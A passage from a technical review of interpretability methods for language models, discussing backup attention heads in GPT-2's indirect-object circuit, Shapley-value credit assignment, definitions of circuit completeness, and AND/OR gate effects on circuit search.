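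Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's removal effect separately, before and after ablating the name movers. The effect changed by at most 0.02 for three of the four heads that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) and rose by 0.10 for the fourth, 10.6. The largest changes were in heads that resemble name movers less closely. The removal effect of 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of 11.2 rose from −0.36 to 0.24, which means 11.2 went from hurting the model's performance to helping it.

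This is consistent with most of the other studies' results, which concern the backups as a group. Their combined direct contribution can triple even if three of the eight heads stay the same. Wang and colleagues also chose the eight by the size of their direct effects after the name movers were removed, not by how much those effects had grown, so a head that had always made a modest contribution could be included.

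The studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues let the rest of the model respond. A head's direct contribution can grow without increasing its removal effect if other heads make up for its loss. Head 10.6 had a higher removal effect, and Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution also rose, from 0.07 to 0.21.

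The three studies also used different replacements for the name movers' outputs. Wang and colleagues used an average over the contrast prompts, which keeps the signal that a name comes next but removes the information about which name. Gong and colleagues used zeros, which remove both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from a single contrast prompt, so the patched heads can still write a name, but an unrelated one. The remaining heads therefore received different inputs in each study and may have responded differently.

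This probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Gong and colleagues repeated their search with four kinds of replacement, including averages and outputs from other prompts, and the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974. When they held the normalization fixed, the documented backups retained about 81% of their growth, so rescaling doesn't account for most of that growth. These results are strong evidence that the group contains real backups, but they don't show that every head in the group is one. A direct test would measure both effects for each of the eight heads, before and after removing the name movers, using the same replacement values throughout.

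For now, it makes sense to call a head a backup only if its effect grows when a named component is removed. By that standard, head 10.2 is a good candidate and 10.6 is a weaker one. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 look more like minor name movers that work alongside the main three. They have a larger effect when restored alone on the contrast prompt than their removal effects suggest, so they aren't fully independent like C. Something in the intact model reduces their importance, but it doesn't seem to be the name movers.

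Head 11.2 is harder to classify. Its effect grows more than that of any other backup Vaidyanathan and colleagues report, but it is already active in the intact model, where it lowers the logit difference. The term "backup" suggests a component that stays inactive until another fails, which doesn't exactly describe any of these heads.

### Credit for a dormant component

Suppose a component really wrote nothing until another one failed. The case against crediting it for the ordinary behavior is the same as the case against blaming Billy, whose rock never touched the bottle. An account of how the model produced "Mary" on a particular prompt should list what contributed to that answer, and the component did not contribute. If researchers credited it for what it would have done, they would also have to credit every other component that could take over after some combination of removals.

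This argument applies to a single prompt, but a behavior spans many prompts. Self-repair varies so much between tokens that a backup head could have little effect on average and still supply the answer on prompts where the main heads attend to the wrong name. It would then share credit for the behavior, even if it deserved none on most prompts. Average effects don't show whether this happens, so researchers would need to look for prompts on which the head is active without ablation.

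A permanently dormant component also seems unlikely to develop a useful function. Training adjusts a component according to the slope of the model's error, and in Gong and colleagues' proof the backup's slope is zero whenever the main components work. If they always worked, training without dropout would have no direct way to shape the backup. Wang and colleagues also thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but they thought redundancy was more likely when researchers study only a small portion of the text a model learned from. A head that seems to be only a backup on IOI may contribute regularly to the model's predictions on other text.

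So in the invented system, B gets no credit for the 10 points scored with everything on, but it gets credit for 4 of the 6 points that remain when A is off. To give B a single score, researchers have to decide how much weight each state should have.

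## Dividing credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value sets the weight of each state by averaging over every order in which the components could be switched on. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are components, a *coalition* is the set of components that are on, and the winnings are the model's score in that state.

To find a component's Shapley value, start with everything off, switch the components on one at a time in some order, and record how much the score changes when that component's turn comes. Then average this change over all orders. As a formula:

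φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the credit for component i, n is the number of components, and S runs over every coalition that doesn't include i. |S| is the size of that coalition, and v is the score when only its members are on. The factorial term is the fraction of orderings of the components in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The Shapley value is the only division of credit that satisfies four rules:

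- The credits add up to the difference between the score with everything on and the score with everything off. This is the sum-to-total property.
- Two components that add the same amount to every coalition get equal credit.
- A component that adds nothing to any coalition gets no credit.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, a component's credit for it is the sum of its credits for those two.

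Because of the last rule, a component's credit for the average score on a set of prompts is the average of its credits on the individual prompts.

### The four-component system

Multiplying out the formula for the invented system gives

score = 6a + 4b + 2c − 4ab + 2ad

The last rule lets us divide each term as a separate game. Only A affects the term 6a, so A gets all 6 points. In −4ab, A and B are interchangeable and the other components do nothing, so A and B get −2 each. Likewise, A and D get 1 each from 2ad.

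| Term | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4b | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2c | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −4ab | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2ad | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Averaging over orders gives the same result. A adds 6 points, minus 4 if B is already on and plus 2 if D is already on. B and D each come before A in half of all orders, so A's average contribution is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5.

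The direct effects of 8, 0, 2 and 0 also add up to 10. But they credit A with both points from the term 2ad, which depends on A and D in the same way, so they break the rule of equal treatment. The Shapley value uses only the scores of the 16 combinations, so it contains no information about which component writes the answer and which one steers it.

Each Shapley value in the table is also the average of the component's removal and restoration effects. For A, that is (4 + 6)/2 = 5. The restoration effect contains only the component's own term, while the removal effect also contains the full value of every interaction involving it. Their average therefore includes half of each interaction, which is each component's Shapley share when two components interact.

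When three components interact, Shapley values give each one a third of the interaction, but averaging a component's removal and restoration effects gives it half. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) includes a system that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. Researchers turn an input off by replacing it with a random bit. A single random bit makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the prediction improves only when all three inputs are on, and the average squared error then falls by 1/2. Each input therefore has a removal effect of 1/2 and a restoration effect of 0, which average to 1/4. The three averages add up to 3/4, more than the total improvement of 1/2, whereas the three Shapley values of 1/6 add up to 1/2.

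The average is always exact with only two players, such as one head and the rest of the model. Using Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements with unrelated names, name mover 9.9 would get 1.43 of the 3.68-point difference between the two prompts, and S-inhibition head 8.6 would get 0.60. Each head's credit comes from a separate two-player game, so the credits for all 144 heads need not add up to 3.68.

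### Filters, attention heads and channels

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) ran an early large-scale test of Shapley values on Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, each of which responds to a visual pattern. They used the network's accuracy as the score and turned a filter off by fixing its output at its average. Removing the 10 filters with the highest estimated Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect.

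They also ranked filters by their importance for recognizing a single category, such as zebras. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values did more damage than removing those with the largest effects when removed one at a time. This is evidence that averaging over coalitions finds filters that single removals miss. It supports the ranking, but not the exact share of credit each filter gets.

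Shapley values can also be negative. In a network that classified faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters that lowered accuracy on a test set balanced by race and gender. Turning off the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%.

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) used negative values in a similar way on XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 attention heads. After training the model in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they estimated each head's value in 15 languages. They then removed the heads whose values were very likely negative, between four and nine per language. Accuracy rose in every language, by an average of 1.6 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant in 12 of them. Removing the same number of random heads usually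 lowered accuracy.

One head had a positive value for Swahili and strongly negative values for the other 14 languages. Since Shapley values add across games, its value for all 15 languages together would be negative. A researcher who computed only the combined value would conclude that the head was harmful and miss that it helps with Swahili.

Researchers can also divide credit within one head. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, treat a head's query, key and value as three players, each taking its activity from either the original or the contrast prompt. There are only eight combinations, so they can calculate the credits exactly. For the query:

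φ_Q = ⅓[S(Q) − S(none)] + ⅙[S(QK) − S(K)] + ⅙[S(QV) − S(V)] + ⅓[S(QKV) − S(KV)]

S is the head's score when the listed channels come from the original prompt. On IOI, the query gets most of the credit in name movers, consistent with path patching evidence that S-inhibition heads influence them through their queries. In the S-inhibition heads, the key gets most of the credit, although path patching showed that inputs through their values are important too. The two methods measure different things. Saurez and colleagues score how well a head's output aligns with the direction that separates the two answers, but much of the S-inhibition heads' effect comes through other heads, which this score doesn't capture.

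The choice of score matters even more in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026). The paper divides the value of each interaction equally among the heads involved, then drops all interactions of three or more heads to save computation. Its score is the entropy of the positions the heads attend to most, which measures how varied those positions are, not how well the model performs. The paper's pairwise terms also have the opposite sign from what its general formula gives, so heads that duplicate each other's information gain credit instead of losing it. These values are therefore poor evidence of what each head contributes to a behavior.

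### SHAP values from a separate classifier

Some studies report Shapley values for attention heads that divide credit for a separate classifier's prediction, not for the language model's answer. In these studies, researchers train the classifier on data about the language model's heads and then apply SHAP, a widely used method that computes Shapley values for the input features of a predictive model.

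Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, did this with models that complete Java code. They grouped each head's attention patterns into types and trained a classifier to predict from them whether the model's completion was correct. The classifier was right 55–70% of the time, depending on the task, and they used SHAP values to identify the heads it relied on. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) also computes SHAP values for heads from a separate classifier, a logistic regression.

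Katzy and colleagues then switched heads off in the language model itself. If the SHAP values measured contributions to correct answers, removing the heads with the most positive values should lower accuracy, and removing those with the most negative values should raise it. Removing a few heads from either end improved accuracy, with a net gain of up to 271 correct answers in 2,000 attempts at predicting the end of a line. Removing many heads from either end made performance collapse. Heads with large positive or negative SHAP values were influential, but the sign didn't show whether a head was helping.

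### Estimating the values

An exact calculation for n components requires scoring all 2ⁿ coalitions, so each additional component doubles the work. Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 combinations of 10 IOI heads in about 21 minutes on one processor, repeating the experiment with five sets of prompts.

For larger sets, researchers sample random orders and average the changes. This estimate is unbiased, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. In the invented system, 100 random orders would leave a typical error of about 0.19 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for D. C would have no error because it adds 2 in every order. Components with large interactions are therefore the hardest to estimate.

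Held and Yang used this bound on the error after t samples:

error ≤ σ √(2 log(3/δ)/t) + 3R log(3/δ)/t

Here σ is the standard deviation of the observed changes, R is their range, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With the paper's settings (R = 1 and δ = 0.1), the second term alone is about 1 percentage point of accuracy after 1,000 samples, which is large compared with the effect of most heads.

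Ghorbani and Zou saved time by no longer sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling took about 100,000 samples per filter, while their method took fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The two sets of estimates agreed closely, with an R² of 0.975. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same strategy to find the most important neurons in a network that learns tasks one after another.

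*Truncation* reduces computation further by skipping the coalitions with few components on. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters one at a time and stopped once accuracy fell below a threshold, counting all later changes as zero. This is reasonable if the score stays near its floor. On IOI it would miss some effects, because ablating the remaining heads still changes the logit difference after the circuit's 26 heads have been removed.

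Held and Yang truncated whenever fewer than half the heads remained, to favor a head's effect in a nearly complete network, but this changes what the estimate measures. If we average only the changes in the invented system that leave at least two components on, A gets 4.33, B 0.67, C 2 and D 1.67. These figures move toward the removal effects of 4, 0, 2 and 2, and they sum to 8.67 instead of 10. B, the backup, loses the most, falling from 2 points to 0.67.

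Other shortcuts rely on assumptions about how components interact. *MinShap* (2026) treats heads, MLP blocks or whole circuits as players and assumes that a player that adds nothing to a coalition will still add nothing when other players join that coalition. The paper warns that redundancy, nonlinear interactions and self-repair can violate this assumption. In the invented system, D violates it because D adds nothing when only C is on but 2 points once A is on too.

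Averaging slopes between the two prompts takes even less computation, and in the invented system it gave the same 5, 2, 2 and 1. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, as a counterpart of a Shapley method for quantities that vary continuously. The results match exactly here because the score is linear in each switch, which is rarely true of a trained network.

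### Copies and split components

If two components are exact copies and either one alone can supply 6 points, each gets a Shapley value of 3. With three copies, each gets 2. A different component that independently supplies 4 points would rank above each of the two copies, even though it would rank below a single, uncopied component that supplied the 6 points. A researcher who kept only the top-ranked component would then discard the more important mechanism.

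Ghorbani and Zou's face classifier may illustrate this. When they retrained it with dropout, the filters' Shapley values moved closer to zero and the network became more robust to losing its most valuable filters, although removing the top 30 still destroyed performance. We would expect both changes if dropout had spread the same functions across more filters.

Splitting a component can also change the credit of its partners, even though the partners themselves stay the same. In the invented system, A gets 5 points. If we divide D into two parts that are both necessary, the interaction has three members and A's credit falls to 4.67. If either part is enough on its own, A's credit rises to 5.33.

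A defender of the method can reply that equal shares are correct for equal copies, and that researchers who want to credit the mechanism should treat the copies as one player. This works when they know which components are copies. Removal effects handle copies worse, since each would get zero credit. But the reply also means that a component's Shapley value depends on the list of players, so a claim that a head deserves half the credit must include that list.

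### States the model never enters

The formula gives equal weight to every coalition size, so with 144 heads as players, half the weight goes to states in which fewer than half of the other heads are on. No ordinary prompt puts the model in such a state. A heavily ablated model may not perform the task at all, so a head could gain or lose credit for how it behaves in a model that barely works.

This objection concerns the weights that Shapley values give to different ablated states. It can't rule out intervention altogether, because any ablation, even of a single head, creates an unusual state. Heavily ablated states are relevant if researchers want to know how a model would perform after extensive damage. But there is little reason to count them as much as states close to normal when explaining an answer the intact model gave.

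Mixture-of-experts models do run on coalitions, because a router sends each token to a few of many blocks, called experts, and leaves the others inactive. *SHAPE* (2026) uses the coalitions the router chooses to estimate which experts researchers can remove. This avoids many artificial states, but credits averaged only over the coalitions that occur may not add up to the total. Gong and colleagues instead measure each component's effect before and after one specified removal, without averaging over other possible removals, which suits an auditor with a particular intervention in mind.

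### What "off" means, and what "on" means

The four rules determine a unique division only after researchers have decided each coalition's score, which depends on how they switch a player off. Sundararajan and Najmi review several ways to switch off input features and find that the methods give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

In one of their examples, a function equals y² and doesn't use x. The input to explain is x = 5, y = 5, a rare combination in the data. To switch a feature off, the method averages the function over all data points that match the features still on. No other combination in the data has x = 5, so knowing x reveals y, and x gets half of the 22.5 points of credit. This satisfies the rule about idle players because x changes the average, even though it has no effect on the function the researcher wanted to explain.

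They solve this by taking the values for absent features from one chosen baseline input, which guarantees that unused features get no credit. Patching from a contrast prompt is the equivalent for components. Interpretability researchers set components' outputs directly, so they avoid the error in the y² example. But they still choose among different games. Held and Yang replaced heads' outputs with zeros, Ghorbani and Zou used averages, and Saurez and colleagues used a contrast prompt.

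Researchers also define "on" differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored name mover 9.9 by inserting its saved output from the original prompt, which raised the logit difference by 2.575. In the experiment by Aghilar and colleagues, a head that is on computes its output from whatever input reaches it. Turning on 9.9 changed the logit difference by −0.052 when the other nine heads were ablated, including the four S-inhibition heads that normally direct it to "Mary". The studies also used different replacement values, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is too large to treat the two figures as estimates of the same contribution.

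The four rules select one answer once researchers specify the original and contrast prompts, the replacement values and the meaning of "on". But the rules give no reason to prefer the game defined by those choices over another.

### Backups and steady helpers

B and C both have a Shapley value of 2, although C always adds 2 points and B adds 4 points only when A is off. An auditor who saw only the Shapley values would expect the same result from disabling either one.

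Aghilar and colleagues propose reporting three numbers for each component. The *unique* part is the least it adds to any coalition. The *redundant* part is how much more than that it adds when everything else is off. The *synergistic* part is how much more it adds in its best coalition than when everything else is off.

| Component | Shapley value | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
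| A | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

This separates B from C and identifies the 2 points that A contributes in every state. However, the numbers no longer divide up the score. They add up to 16 because the same points can count toward several components. They also depend on extremes, so one unusual coalition can determine a component's profile.

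The ranges are wide in GPT-2 small. For some of the 10 IOI heads that Aghilar and colleagues studied, these are the effects on the logit difference of turning the head on:

| Head | Class | Smallest effect | Effect with the other nine off | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.271 | −0.052 | 0.534 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 0.153 | 0.191 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | 0.783 |
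| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 0.467 | 1.815 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.222 | 0.369 | 1.508 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.041 | −0.020 | 0.441 |

A head's Shapley value in this game must lie between its smallest and largest effects. Head 8.6 helps in every combination, but its largest effect is nearly six times its smallest. Head 9.6 helps slightly in some combinations but does considerable harm in others. Aghilar and colleagues attribute the harm to head 9.6 acting as a backup or negative name mover, but the original IOI study lists it as one of the three main name movers. The harm more likely arises because other heads, such as the negative name movers, respond to what head 9.6 writes.

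Reporting the interaction terms would give more detail. The invented system's five terms are enough to recover all 16 scores, and a reader can use those scores to calculate every removal effect, restoration effect and Shapley value. The terms also identify B's partner, which the three-part profile does not. But 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so in practice researchers have to choose which interactions to measure.

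Most papers measure interactions only between pairs of components. *Hedonic Neurons* (2025) measures the cross-interaction between two MLP neurons with the sign reversed, so a positive result indicates that the neurons depend on each other and a negative result indicates redundancy. The paper says a positive result means that removing both neurons does more damage than the two separate removals combined, but under its formula the joint removal does less.

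Pairwise scores can also mislead when three components interact. In the system with three binary inputs, no pair has any effect until the third input is on, so some standard measures give every pair a score of zero and miss the interaction. Others average over whether the third input is on and give each pair a score of magnitude 1/4, which wrongly suggests that the inputs interact in pairs. Researchers can check for this by measuring a pair's interaction with different sets of other components on. If the result changes, at least one more component is involved.

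Aghilar and colleagues recorded each pair's strongest positive and negative interaction over all combinations of the other eight heads. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head averaged 0.383 for the positive interaction and 0.003 for the negative, so these heads reinforce each other in at least some combinations and show almost no redundancy in any. The duplicate token head and the induction head showed the reverse, with 0 for the positive interaction and 0.226 for the negative. This fits their roles in the circuit, where both send information about the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads and each can partly replace the other.

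## Completeness: what an explanation may leave out

Shapley values always add up to the whole score, which the attribution literature calls "completeness". In circuit research, the word usually means that researchers haven't missed an important component, which they check in several ways. An explanation can therefore be complete in one sense and badly incomplete in another.

| Sense of "completeness" | What has to be true |
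|---|---|
| Sum-to-total property | The credits add up to the whole effect |
| Knockout completeness | The circuit and the model stay alike when researchers remove the same components from both |
| Loss on removal | The behavior disappears when researchers ablate the circuit |
| Completeness score of an attribution graph | Most of the influence in the graph comes from identified features, not from unexplained error terms |

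The Alan Turing Institute's *Completeness* page uses the word to mean that credits sum to the total ("Attributions fully account for model output"), and lists nine techniques under it, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Credits can sum to the total and still hide a component. In the invented system, the direct effects of A, B, C and D are 8, 0, 2 and 0, which add up to all 10 points but don't reveal that B or D exists.

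### Faithfulness, knockout completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. M is the whole model, S is the set of components in the circuit, and F is the average logit difference. S \ K is the circuit without the components in a set K.

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(S)|

incompleteness for K = |F(S \ K) − F(M \ K)|

minimality score of v = |F(S \ (K and v)) − F(S \ K)|

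A circuit is faithful if the first gap is small. It is complete if the incompleteness is small for every subset K of the circuit. It is minimal if every component v in the circuit has a high minimality score for at least one K. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* explains that F(S) is the model's score with everything outside the circuit removed.

In the invented system, the circuit {A, C, D} scores 6 + 2 + 2 = 10, the same as the full system, so it is 100% faithful. When A is removed from both, the circuit falls to 2, because only C still contributes, but the full system falls only to 6, because B supplies 4 points. The incompleteness is 4 for every K that contains A and 0 for every other K.

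Adding B to the circuit closes the gap, and B passes the minimality test because removing it causes a 4-point drop once A is gone. The definition lets researchers choose K because a backup could never pass if they had to test it in the intact circuit. This choice also makes the test lenient, since a component passes if it matters after even one set of removals, however unusual.

### How the IOI circuit scored

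The IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, leaving a faithfulness gap of 0.46. It uses 1.1% of all head-token position pairs, because Wang and colleagues kept each head only at the positions where it performs its role. The 87% depends heavily on the ablation method.

Faithfulness alone would not have justified a circuit of 26 heads. Wang and colleagues compared it with a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backups, the negative name movers and a few of the early heads. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so by this measure it did at least as well as the full circuit. This may be partly because it lacks the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference.

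Knockouts did separate the two circuits. The 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues chose sets to remove in three ways:

- They drew ten sets at random.
- They removed one whole class at a time, such as all the name movers.
- They built ten sets greedily, adding whichever head increased the incompleteness most.

When the same random sets or whole classes of heads were removed from both, the full circuit's performance stayed close to the model's. The naive circuit often performed much worse than the model. But the greedy search found sets of heads for which the full circuit's incompleteness reached 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference. It found similarly large gaps for the naive circuit. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

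Random sets can miss such failures. Suppose a gap appears only when three particular heads are all missing. A random subset includes all three one time in eight, so ten subsets would miss the gap 26% of the time. If the gap requires six particular heads to be missing, ten subsets would miss it 85% of the time. The good results on random sets show that large gaps are not typical, but they are little evidence about the worst case.

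The class results support Wang and colleagues' account of what each class does, because the circuit correctly predicts the effect of losing a whole function. The greedy results show that the circuit fails to predict the effect of disabling some combinations of its heads. Missing backups are one possible cause of such gaps. Adding the heads that Gong and colleagues identified to a circuit without backups brought it closer to the model, while adding random heads did not.

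Every head in the IOI circuit passed the minimality test, scoring at least 1% of the original logit difference (about 0.04). For most heads, removing the rest of their class was enough to reveal an effect, but some needed a more carefully chosen set K of other heads to remove. Wang and colleagues accept that some heads contribute little individually.

Minimality is harder to judge when a function is spread across many heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how language models learn invented labels from examples in the prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the type of each sentence into the position of its label. Together, the top twenty carry 64–92% of this effect, but none carries more than 5%. Removing six of the named heads did no more damage than removing six random heads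 from the same layers. Each head contributes only part of a clear collective function, so a test that removes one or a few from the intact model could wrongly reject them all.

### Removing the whole circuit

Many later studies avoid the search for informative sets by making a single knockout, in which they remove the entire circuit and check whether the behavior survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines completeness this way:

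completeness = [F(M \ S) − F(none)] / [F(M) − F(none)]

F(none) is the score with the whole model ablated. The result for a perfect circuit is 0, because removing it lowers the score as much as removing everything. In the invented system, removing {A, C, D} leaves B, which scores 4, so the result is 4/10 = 0.4.

This is Wang and colleagues' knockout test with K equal to the whole circuit, apart from the scaling. Their faithfulness test is the same comparison with K empty. The two scores that papers usually report are therefore the two extreme cases of knockout completeness, and a circuit can pass both but fail when K is only part of the circuit. For example, suppose a component outside the circuit helps only when A, a component in the circuit, is missing and B, another component in the circuit, is present. The outside component has no effect when the circuit is intact or entirely removed,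 so neither test would detect it.

The advantage of a single knockout is repeatability. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, searched for a circuit with five random seeds and scored the results both ways. With 30 random knockouts per circuit, the incompleteness for one search method averaged 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The score for removing the whole circuit averaged 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The two averages are on different scales, so only the spread is comparable. The lower spread makes removing the whole circuit more convenient for comparing search methods, but it doesn't make up for the knockouts that researchers no longer test.

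Readers also have to check whether a perfect circuit scores 0 or 1 for completeness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) removed 75 circuits from Pythia language models of various sizes. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of them and to 0.44% for the other six. The paper gives those six a completeness of 0.998, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on its scale.

Such decisive results show that the behavior depends on the circuit, but other tasks may depend on it just as much, as with Li and Subramani's circuits of heads and MLP blocks. Ablation can also have too large an effect. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' measurements, ablating the IOI circuit removed 129% of the difference between the prompts, giving a completeness of −0.29 on a scale where 0 is perfect. The formula does not account for heads outside the circuit that push toward the wrong name.

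Another check is to remove the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with circuits that distinguish living from nonliving things. After removing circuits that had been at least 85% faithful, the researchers ran the same search method, EAP-IG, on the remaining connections. In all four models, the new circuits had almost no faithfulness. This is good evidence against a second compact circuit that EAP-IG can find. As the paper acknowledges, a backup might still appear with a different search objective or other prompts, or might involve many more connections.

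### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues explain why some searches produce incomplete circuits by looking at how a component combines the inputs it receives from earlier components. They describe three types of combination. An AND gate needs every input, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately and the effects add up.

A search based on removal starts with everything on. Cutting any input to an AND gate disables it, and cutting any input to an ADDER gate weakens it, so the search finds all the inputs to both. Cutting one input to an OR gate has no effect while the others are still working, so the search can miss it. A search based on restoration starts with everything off. It finds the inputs to an OR gate, because any one of them switches the gate on, but it can miss the inputs to an AND gate, because no single input can switch it on.

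| Search | AND inputs found | OR inputs found | ADDER inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | All | One at most | All |
| Restoration | One at most | All | All |

When two inputs feed an OR gate, some search methods find one input and others find neither. ACDC, an automated search, tests connections in turn and permanently deletes any that seem unimportant. It deletes whichever input it tests first, which makes the other essential, so it keeps that one. The resulting circuit therefore depends on the order of testing. Edge Pruning learns a mask that switches connections on and off together, and it also tends to keep one input. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each connection's effect while all the others are on, so it finds neither input.

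A faithful circuit needs only one input to each OR gate, because one is enough to make the gate work, so a search that rewards small circuits will leave out the rest. To pass the removal test, a circuit must include all the inputs to an OR gate, because any input left in the model keeps the gate working. For an AND gate, a faithful circuit needs every input, but the removal test requires only one, because removing one disables the gate.

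The invented system shows the same pattern: judging components by their removal effects gives {A, C, D}, while using their restoration effects gives {A, B, C}.

| Circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Score left after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| {A, C, D}, found by removal | 10 | 4 |
| {A, B, C}, found by restoration | 8 | 0 |
| All four components | 10 | 0 |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues combine the two searches by adding their objectives, which at most doubles the computation. They also classify connections by which search finds them. Connections found only by removal belong to AND gates, those found only by restoration to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates.

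This would correctly classify B, C and D in the invented system, but it would label A an ADDER input because A has some effect whether the others are on or off, and so appears in both circuits. A actually forms an imperfect OR with B and an AND with D. The combined search finds every component here, but its labels are less reliable when a component has mixed roles. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDER inputs will also be mislabeled because they appear in only one circuit, so the researchers kept the two circuits about the same size.

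They acknowledge that other gates may exist, such as XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Changing either input alone always flips the result, so both searches would find both inputs and classify them as an ADDER, even though the inputs cancel when both are on.

To check the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, the researchers cut one or two inputs to the same component and measured how much of its effect on the output probabilities remained:

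| Gate | Effect with both inputs | With one input | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0 |

The results fit the definitions closely. Part of this fit is automatic, since the researchers classified connections as OR inputs when removing each one alone had little effect. Removing both OR inputs eliminated the effect, which is stronger evidence because the classification did not guarantee it.

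The gates also match the known roles of the IOI heads. AND gates mostly combine inputs with different functions. For example, name movers need input from both S-inhibition heads and induction heads. OR gates mostly combine inputs with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. The three name movers feed the output through an ADDER gate.

### What the combined search achieved

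Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested the combined search on IOI, on the task that requires a year later than the one in the prompt, and on a task about reflexive pronouns, where "Many girls insulted" calls for "themselves". On all three tasks, removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a circuit of the same size found by removal alone. These are the accuracies that remained on IOI after the researchers removed circuits of 1,000 connections:

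| Search method | Removal only | Restoration only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Most of the improvement came from restoration, and the combined search was only 1 to 3 percentage points better than restoration alone. But restoration alone produced clearly less faithful circuits, which is the reason to combine the methods. Even the combined circuits left about a quarter to a third of the accuracy intact, so they were still far from complete at this size. With 5,000 connections, the remaining accuracy fell to between 9% and 21%.

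The combined circuits also varied less between runs. The researchers repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair of circuits differed. For Edge Pruning with 1,000 connections, combining the searches reduced the average difference by about 90 connections on IOI, 98 on the year task and 108 on the pronoun task. The reductions were 20 to 24 for ACDC and about 5 for EAP. We would expect such reductions if removal searches choose arbitrarily among the inputs to an OR gate.

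Faithfulness barely changed. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Zhu and colleagues conceded that without a significant difference in faithfulness, it was hard to show that their circuits were better, and that their contribution was largely theoretical. The published version still describes the two kinds of circuit as about equally faithful. EAP is an exception because its removal search finds no input to an OR gate, so it leaves out something faithfulness requires.

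The concession is fair, but the result also follows from the theory. Once a circuit contains one working input to each OR gate, adding the others can't make it more faithful. The combined search is therefore of little use to a researcher who only wants a small circuit that reproduces the behavior, but it is more useful to an auditor who plans to disable the circuit, because the extra inputs could keep the behavior going.

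### Attribution graphs and their error terms

An *attribution graph* explains a model's answer to a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build such graphs from the features of a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, which they train to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. Only about a hundred features are active on each token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graph shows how the active features influence one another and the answer.

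The transcoder's reproduction is imperfect, so the researchers add error nodes that supply whatever is missing. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. The connections into each feature then add up exactly to its input, so the graph has the sum-to-total property by construction. But most of that total could come from error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much influence avoids the error nodes. They take the absolute value of every connection and scale the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. Multiplying the connections along a path gives the path's strength, and adding up all the paths between two nodes gives the influence of one on the other. If W is the table of scaled connections, the table of influences is

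W + W² + W³ + … = (I − W)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. They use these influences to calculate two scores:

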